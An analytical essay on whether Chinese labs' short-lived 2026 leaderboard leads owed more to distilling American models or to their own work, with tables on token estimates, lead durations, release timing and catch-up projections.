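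In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek stated that V3's base model, from which it built R1, had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Of the 800,000 examples it used late in R1's training, about 600,000 were reasoning examples generated by an earlier version of R1, and most of the rest came from V3's training data or from V3 itself.

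Reviewers could check whether this account was coherent, but they could not inspect everything DeepSeek had trained on. Even so, the largest known gain in R1's development, which R1-Zero made in competition mathematics, is hard to attribute to distillation, because a program, not a rival's model, checked the answers. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. Text from OpenAI's models may have improved the base model, but R1's tie with o1 in mathematics probably owed more to fast following and DeepSeek's own work.

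On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used Grok 4, four versions of Claude, two of Gemini and five of ChatGPT to make training data. CyberScoop says the data was for DeepSeek's "R1 and R3 models", presumably R1 and V3. But xAI released Grok 4 more than five months after R1, so at least part of the list must concern later models.

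According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also objected that DeepSeek's training cost of about $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. The objection is another reason not to compare the figure with an American lab's whole budget, but it does not make the figure false.

### What 16 million exchanges could teach

The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, whose model Claude was a target. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

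Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in all, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The table shows each lab's total at those averages, next to Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion tokens for the examples used to fine-tune R1.

| Lab | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
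| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |

By these estimates, only MiniMax's share was more than 15 times as large as R1's data, and DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's data. CNAS's argument that even one lab's share would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude" is therefore too strong.

Moonshot and MiniMax nevertheless had enough text to teach a model a great deal about using tools, planning long tasks and fixing programs, the skills they targeted. Most of the model's knowledge of the world had to come from elsewhere, since 85 billion tokens is only about half a percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2's base model. A collection of this size is not much use to a lab without its own strong base model.

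DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. These grades could not have supplied the rewards for a full run of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training (10,400 rounds of 32 problems, with 16 answers each), so at one answer per exchange Claude could have graded fewer than 3% of them. But DeepSeek could have used the grades to train or check its own grading model, which is probably a better use of a small number of expensive requests. In other exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, or to rewrite answers on politically sensitive subjects in a form Chinese censors would accept.

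Moonshot's targets included computer vision and agents that operate a computer. This fits the development of Kimi K2.5, which came out a month before Anthropic's report and, unlike K2 Thinking, could read images. But Anthropic did not say which Kimi models had benefited.

The number of exchanges does not closely match the labs' success. MiniMax made almost four times as many as Moonshot and nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but its language models took fewer leads in this period than Moonshot's. If distillation were the main reason for the leads, the heaviest user should have done better. The comparison is rough, since some exchanges are far more useful than others and Anthropic could count only those it detected.

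Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Anthropic competes with all three labs and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it said the findings helped justify those restrictions. However, OpenAI and Google have also reported similar activity, although CNAS notes that Google did not name the companies behind it.

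The September advisory extends the charges to three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web, the agencies alleged that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, on 16 June. A few billion tokens would be comparable to R1's fine-tuning data, so they could have affected GLM-5.2, but the dates alone cannot show that they did.

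### American followers

Meta reports that its own models generated the synthetic training data for Llama 3.1, including more than 2.7 million programming examples. Meta found that training the largest Llama on its own answers did not help, and could even hurt, until it added checks such as running the code. This is a disadvantage of having no stronger model to learn from. xAI said Grok's mention of OpenAI was accidental. Grok 4's lead owed more visibly to heavy reinforcement learning than to imitation.

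American companies also learn from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes Western labs using them as teachers and as sources of synthetic data, citing Thinking Machines' Inkling model as an example. An open-weight model is a convenient teacher because its users can see the probabilities it assigns to each word. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models, up from 1% two years earlier. Most of these adaptations modify Qwen directly, so the figure reflects how widely developers build on Chinese models and doesn't show how often they distill them.

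### The accusation against Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 22 July, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched access methods to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that Moonshot had not commented by the next day. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that the United States might impose sanctions on Chinese labs if it found proof of copying.

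China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that large American companies considered the technique common in the industry. The points about American companies support a complaint about double standards better than they rebut the accusation, since Moonshot could still have used the technique even if it is common.

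The ministry's other argument was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be copies. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the company Snorkel AI, made the same argument about K3. He said that Fable had been public only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a slightly longer period:

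| Date in 2026 | Event | Days on which Fable 5 was available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend access for everyone | 3 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 3 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 | 18 |

Fable was therefore available for 18 of the 37 days before K3's release. Initial training takes months, so Fable could not have played a large role in K3's. The text used for that training also reportedly ends in early 2026, before Fable existed.

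But the argument fails for the final stages of training, which need much less data. Suppose that Moonshot had wanted as many tokens from Fable as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. At Lambert's averages, it would have needed 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges, or 8 to 20% of the number that Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and token, so with K3's 104 billion active parameters the computation would be:

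6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations

A thousand chips that each manage 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under four hours. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the data and test the result, but 18 days could have been enough. It certainly had some access to Fable in this period, because it published results from its own tests of the model.

The dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled other American models. Claude Opus 4.8 had been available since 28 May, and earlier Claude models for much longer. In September, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train the K2 and K3 series. Moonshot could have relied heavily on the older models and used Fable only at the end. Hancock's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but a weak one to the claim that distillation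 helped.

Lambert doubted the accusation for a different reason. He thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and labs rely more on reinforcement learning. If training on a better model's answers were enough, he argued, anyone could catch up with GLM or K3 that way, and nobody had. This is strong evidence that imitation is not sufficient, but it doesn't show whether K3 would have been as good without imitation. It also applies less to using a stronger model as a judge, which is itself part of reinforcement learning.

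Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 was the first sign that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". K3 clearly beat Fable in Arena's ranking for front-end coding. A model that had only imitated Fable's answers would be unlikely to do that, so Moonshot must have added something of its own in that field. Arena's votes cannot show where the rest of K3's ability came from.

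### Moonshot's own explanation

Moonshot credited K3's progress to better engineering. It claimed that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, meaning that K2 would have needed about 2.5 times as much computation for the same improvement. Besides Kimi Delta Attention, the changes include Attention Residuals, which improve the flow of information between the model's layers.

The claim would explain a lot if it is right. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and K2 has about 32 billion, so K3 needed about 3.25 times as much computation for each token of training text. If Moonshot used the same amount of text for both, K3's training was equivalent to a K2 run of about eight times the original size:

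3.25 × 2.5 ≈ 8.1

An increase like this should produce a much better model even without help from Claude. The Decoder reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If true, this strengthens the case that scale mattered.

However, the 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own. The published weights show K3's design but not how efficiently it learned, so checking the figure would require training models of both designs at several sizes. The figure also includes gains from better data, and Claude could have produced or selected some of that data. The efficiency claim and the distillation charge can therefore both be true.

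Other researchers question how original the design was. Gavin Leech, whose estimates thezvi quotes, regarded several of K3's new features as already known to the leading labs or similar to existing techniques, which would make them fast following as much as invention. Leech set aside one improvement because he thought it saved computing power without making the model more capable. Another commenter replied that such savings do improve capability, and thezvi agreed, since a lab can use the saved computing power for a larger model.

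### Weak hacking skills as evidence

The Decoder raised the theory that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's filtered answers, and K3's weakness at hacking would fit that theory. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured abilities that outside customers could hardly have copied.

If this explanation is right, K3 should be weak where Claude refuses to help and strong elsewhere. The first prediction fails in biology. K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgment in computational biology, although Fable refused most of the test's requests, according to thezvi. The second fails in advanced mathematics.

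The gap between hacking and programming ability fits the theory of distillation from Claude, but it is weak evidence because there are simpler explanations. One commenter on K3 suggested that Moonshot had left hacking out of the model's training data, as Z.ai was said to have done with GLM-5.2. Hacking may also be harder for models than ordinary programming. Kimi K2 Thinking already had the same gap in November 2025, seven months before Anthropic released Fable with what it called its strongest safeguards to date.

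### How much it helped

The US agencies gave distillation the largest role. In their September advisory, they called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They wrote more cautiously that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A Reuters investigation, republished by AsiaOne on 17 November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found less agreement. An unnamed US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling it one factor among several, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

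Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that researchers used American models openly. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents.

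These projects mostly gave small models a particular skill, and some of the teacher models were old. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the Meituan paper appeared, so training on its outputs could hardly have brought a model up to the frontier of 2026. The documents are good evidence that distillation was widespread in China, but not that it produced the leads. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

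CNAS infers that distillation brings a large benefit, because "it would be a remarkable strategic error" for the companies to invest so much in it if it were not worthwhile. But it could be worthwhile without contributing much. At Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, 6.4 billion tokens would cost about $320,000, which is little for a company that can train a model of K3's size. thezvi says Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story".

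Leech went further and guessed at percentages for K3's unusually large gains on benchmarks:

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks and common uses, with shallow generalization | 45% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the tests | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Genuine improvement on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Inventions the leading labs did not already have | 10% |

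He gave only 3 of the 15 points for distillation to imitating Claude's text. The other 12 were for using leading models as judges, to grade Moonshot's own synthetic data and select K3's best attempts. These are one person's guesses, but the split is plausible because a lab near the frontier would find judgments the hardest thing to produce by itself. It also means that people who look for traces of imitation in K3's writing could miss most of what Moonshot gained.

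Changes in access may provide better evidence. Kratsios argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the lag should grow once the blocking works. The agencies have recommended that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, though The Next Web warns that customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers without knowing it.

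ByteDance could provide another comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, said in the summer of 2026 that the company would not use distillation to train its models, even if they fell behind those of Chinese rivals (Hess, 2026, *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*). If ByteDance keeps to this and its language models still keep pace with Kimi and GLM, it will be hard to argue that Chinese labs need the outputs of American models to stay close to the frontier. If ByteDance's models fall behind, the cause will be less clear, because the companies also differ in staff, chips and priorities.

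## How long the leads lasted and what ended them

Follower labs typically held first place for two weeks or less. The table lists the leads whose length is known at least roughly. "Independent" means that an outside body measured the lead, and "developer" means that a model's maker reported it. The last day of a lead is the day another lab's model took first place or posted a higher score.

| Model | Ranking or test | First day | Last day | Days | Ended by | Kind |
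|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | AIME 2024 | 20 Jan 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 11 | o3-mini | Tie, developer |
| Grok 3 | Arena, text | 18 Feb 2025 | 4 Mar 2025 | 14 | GPT-4.5 | Independent |
| Grok 4 | Intelligence Index | 9 Jul 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 29 | GPT-5 | Independent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 6 Nov 2025 | By 11 Dec 2025 | At most 35 | GPT-5.2 or an earlier model | Developer |
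| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | AIME 2025 | 1 Dec 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 10 | GPT-5.2 | Developer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 27 Jan 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | 9 | Probably Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer |
| Seedance 2.0 | Arena, text-to-video | 7 Mar–12 May 2026 | By 10 Jun 2026 | At most 95 | Gemini Omni Flash | Independent |
| GLM-5.1 | SWE-bench Pro | 7 Apr 2026 | 16 Apr 2026 | 9 | Probably Claude Opus 4.7 | Near tie, developer |
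| HappyHorse-1.0 | Artificial Analysis, video without sound | By 8 Apr 2026 | After mid-May 2026 | At least 35 | Unknown | Independent |
| GLM-5.2 | PostTrainBench | 16 Jun 2026 | By 16 Jul 2026 | At most 30 | Claude Fable 5 | Tie |
| Kimi K3 | Arena, front-end coding | 16 Jul 2026 | 24–27 Jul 2026 | 8–11 | Claude Opus 5 | Independent |

The median lead for the nine language models was between 9 and 11 days, depending on where the true dates fall within their uncertain ranges. Adding the two video models raises the median to 14 days at most. Grok 4 had the longest lead with a known start and end, but HappyHorse led for longer, and Seedance may have too.

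Anthropic ended all four of the language models' leads in 2026, three of them by releasing a new model. The fourth, GLM-5.2's, ended when Moonshot retested Fable 5, which was a week older than GLM-5.2, and got a much higher score. GLM-5.2's first place therefore probably depended a lot on how the earlier runs had gone.

The leading labs have usually held first place longer than the followers. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for nearly a year, and the median leader on that index held first place for about seven weeks, roughly five times the followers' median. The comparison is imperfect because most of the followers led on a single test, while the ECI combines many. Grok 4 did lead a composite index, but on the ECI it only tied o3, which was almost three months older, at 147.1 points. The leading labs can also lose first place quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top of the ECI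 on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later.

### How Kimi K3 lost first place

Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking on 16 July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Daily News' *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* reports that K3 was still first in the weekly ranking for 20 to 26 July. Opus 5, run at its maximum reasoning effort, had taken first place by 27 July. If Arena compiled the weekly ranking at the end of the week, K3 lost the lead on 26 or 27 July, after 10 or 11 days. If Arena compiled it earlier, the lead could have been as short as eight days.

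Anthropic described Opus 5 as "close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yet it led the Artificial Analysis index on its first day. Its score of 61 was one point higher than Fable 5's and pushed K3 from third place to fourth, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article also reports that Opus 5 led AutomationBench, the other test on which K3 had come first in independent results.

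In front-end coding, though, Opus 5 barely beat K3. At its default effort it ranked third, behind K3, according to Daily News' *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards*. Even at maximum effort, it led K3 by 14 points in early September, according to figures IT之家 reported. With that lead, voters would be expected to prefer Opus 5 about 52% of the time, and the two models' error ranges overlapped. K3 kept second place until the end of August.

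GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then opened a much larger gap. In the week that ended on 6 September, Astra entered the ranking in first place with 1797 points, Fable 5.1 had 1762 and K3 had 1674. Astra's expected win rate against K3 was:

1 / (1 + 10^(−(1797 − 1674)/400)) = 67%

Astra's score came from only 1,199 votes and had an error range of ±24 points. By late November, Astra's score had fallen to 1764 and K3's was 1659, which lowered Astra's expected win rate against K3 to 65%. K3 had dropped from first place to 22nd in four months, mostly because new models entered above it. Its own score fell by only 20 points.

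Anthropic's Opus 5 stayed first for between 35 and 44 days before Astra displaced it. That was at least three times as long as Moonshot's K3 had led the same ranking, even though K3 had a much larger margin over its nearest rival. Opus 5's longer lead was partly due to lucky timing.

### Release pace and timing

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading labs released a model every 213 days on average in the first era of language models, every 120 days in the second, and every 51 days in the third, which began in November 2025. A follower that takes first place now usually faces a new competing model soon afterward.

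The release dates alone can also put a follower ahead. Suppose that a follower is always L days behind the best model that a leader has finished, and releases its own models as soon as they are ready. The leader's newest public model is a days old, and the leader kept it for h days before releasing it. The follower's new model is as good as the leader's best was L days ago. The leader's public model is as good as the leader's best was a + h days ago. The follower therefore takes first place if:

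a + h > L

If a leader holds each model for 30 days before releasing it, a follower 75 days behind can take first place only when the leader's public model is more than 45 days old. The follower then loses the lead at the leader's next release.

| Days between the leader's releases | Share of days on which the follower could take first place | Longest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | 79% | 168 days |
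| 120 | 63% | 75 days |
| 51 | 12% | 6 days |

The follower is equally far behind the leader in every row, but the timing of releases determines whether it takes the lead. If the leader's releases are 51 days apart, a model the follower releases on day 40 comes second, while one released on day 48 leads for three days.

The same reasoning may explain why the followers' leads were so short. A follower has its best chance of taking the lead when the leaders' public models are oldest, and at that point a leader is probably about to release a new one. R1 came out at such a moment in January 2025. If the leads had instead begun at random moments between releases 51 days apart, they would have lasted about 25 days on average.

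Release timing cannot explain every lead, because the formula assumes that the follower is equally far behind in every subject. K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding only 37 days after Fable 5's release, although Fable 5 was clearly better at mathematics. Moonshot had probably put more effort into web design, an advantage that different release dates would not have removed.

### Models held back and then released

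When a leading lab holds a finished model longer before release, h increases and a follower looks closer than it is. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave only selected organizations access. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, with more safety training.

Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February. If so, Fable 5 followed 114 days later, and K3 came 37 days after that, on 16 July. A follower that matched Fable 5 that day would have looked level with Anthropic while being five months behind its internal work. K3 was weaker than Fable 5 overall, so on these assumptions Moonshot was more than five months behind Anthropic, although K3 was only about six weeks behind the public models on the Artificial Analysis index.

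Delays like this are not new, and OpenAI waited almost twice as long to release GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues therefore reject the idea that American safety testing explains the shorter catch-up times of 2026. Their reasoning is fair for the trend, but the delay still affects every estimate of how far apart the labs are on a given day.

In July scaling01 argued that K3 looked so good because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while the rules for releasing them were unclear. scaling01 named GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 as models that had presumably finished training. Both came out by the first week of September, which fits the argument but does not prove that they were ready in July. scaling01 also expected them to be in a different class from any Chinese model. That overstated their lead, since by Raschka's count Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days.

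A leading lab with a finished model in reserve can also choose when to respond to a follower's release. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after K3, too soon to have built it in response, so the model must have been nearly ready when K3 came out. Whether K3 made Anthropic release it sooner is unknown.

### New tests in place of old ones

Some leads stop mattering before a rival clearly overtakes the leader. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers write a benchmark to separate current models, labs improve their scores until the best models are all near the top, and people lose interest in the benchmark. V3.2-Speciale scored 96% on AIME 2025, which left rivals little room to do better, and GPT-5.2 then scored 100%.

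The command-line test Terminal-Bench went through three versions in a few months. In July K3 narrowly led Fable 5 on version 2.1, with 88.3%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 came first on version 3.0 the same month with only 43.5%. By October Artificial Analysis was using version 4.0. K3's lead on version 2.1 did not show how well it would do on the harder tasks in later versions.

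Artificial Analysis had also made its whole index harder before it introduced version 5.0 on 27 October. K3 scored 57 in July, but *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) lists it at 44 on 24 October, though the model had not become worse. This revision explains how the new Claude Opus 5.5 could lead that day with 58 when the older Opus 5 had scored 61 in July.

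A new test tends to favor the leaders at first, because followers cannot tune their models to it in advance and its designers target abilities that only the best models have begun to show. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires models to learn the rules of unfamiliar games, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. ARC Prize reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two earlier versions, so catching up on those would be a minor achievement for a follower.

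### Unequal computing power

Followers with limited computing power have still reached levels that the leaders passed months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Its figure for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is almost seven times as high. V4 Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI, just below GPT-5's 150.0, but it arrived more than eight months later.

Defending a lead is harder, because the follower needs another large training run before it can respond. Moonshot took 99 days to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro. In that time Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. 佘 complains that Chinese companies released only small, fast models between late July and late October. This slightly exaggerates a real difference in pace, since Alibaba updated its large Qwen3.8-Max in early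 September.

More computing power would not have been enough by itself. xAI had plenty, and Grok 4 still lost first place after 29 days.

### The standings from August to December 2026

For a few weeks after K3, Chinese models stayed near the top. In the last week of August, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were second and third in front-end coding, behind Opus 5. On 1 September the four best models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best open model was three points behind the leader on that index and five behind on the ECI, compared with Epoch's average gap of eight.

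The American releases of September and October changed this. The table shows the front-end ranking that IT之家 reported over the autumn, with K3's July result for comparison.

| Week | First place | Best Chinese model | Expected win rate of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 July | Kimi K3, 1679 | Kimi K3, 1st, 1679 | – |
| 31 August–6 September | GPT-6 Astra, 1797 | Qwen3.8-Max (updated), 4th, 1686 | 65% |
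| 9–15 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1838 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12th, 1687 | 70% |
| 16–22 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1824 | Qwen4-Max, 9th, 1751 | 60% |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that K3.1 Pro joined this ranking on 23 October, the day Moonshot began to sell it. The model was better than K3 but far from first. Between the two November weeks it fell from 12th to 17th, mostly because GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4-Max entered above it. Its score dropped by only four points.

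Qwen4-Max did much better with voters who wanted a web page than on longer work. According to IT之家, it ranked 18th in Arena's separate agent ranking the same week, with a net improvement of 7.3%. Fable 5.2 was first with 27.4%, and K3.1 Pro was 24th with 3.9%.

Google led the overall text ranking by the autumn. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon was first in mid-October with 1525 points, when K3 was 16th with 1488. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November. K3.1 Pro never passed K3 in this ranking. In late November it had 1482 points to K3's 1488, a difference within the margin of error, so Moonshot's gains on benchmarks had not made its answers more popular in ordinary conversation.

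Schock puts K3.1 Pro fourth on the Artificial Analysis index on 24 October, 11 points above K3 and three below Opus 5.5. Version 5.0 of the index, which came out three days later, put K3.1 Pro 12 points below Opus 5.5. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

Raschka avoids the problem of changing tests by using the company's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of the best open-weight model, the Chinese K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was another 14 points back, at a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was thus about three months ahead of Ergo and about three months behind the closed leaders.

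Raschka's figures also show how a follower falls back between releases, which fits Mozilla's observation that "the gap resets every release cycle". K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days later, and if K3 was its best open model until then, its lag had grown to 195 days. K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days, but by 3 December it was back up to 93. In the weeks after each release, Moonshot was about two or three months behind, but its average lag over the whole cycle from K3 to K3.1 Pro was nearly five months.

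### The July projections so far

In July scaling01 extrapolated the trends of American and Chinese models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese models would overtake the American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot, which was improving fastest, would pass Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the Chinese models would never overtake the American ones. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on that index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

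It is too early to call either projection right or wrong, but the standings since July give little support to the first, in which Chinese models overtake. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis index at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, 2.2 months for V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. Raschka's figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro come to 3.1 and 2.1 months. The lag at release fell a long way after 2024, but during 2026 it moved up and down between 2 and 3.5 months.

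Moonshot looks unlikely to pass Anthropic by February. In early December, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. The index has also changed so much since July that nobody can check the projection on its original scale.

scaling01 did better with a nearer-term forecast, estimating that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on the ECI around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February. On the Progress Index, no closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score, so K3.1 Pro must have beaten Fable 5, which scaling01 judged to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. Moonshot had therefore reached roughly Mythos Preview's level by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced that model and two months earlier than scaling01 expected. This does not settle the forecast, which was about the ECI, because K3 had lagged further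 on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis' tests.

Mozilla's figures imply an even earlier crossover than late 2027. Based on METR's measurements, it estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. It also finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, so if both rates continued, the open models would catch up after:

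0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be in the summer of 2027. Measurements of largely the same models therefore put the crossover in mid-2027, in late 2027 or never, depending on the test. All three results depend on the trends continuing unchanged. By scaling01's count, the trend has changed once or twice in about five years, with the first reasoning models in 2024 and arguably with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A leading lab started the change both times, and another such change before late 2027 would upset any of these dates.
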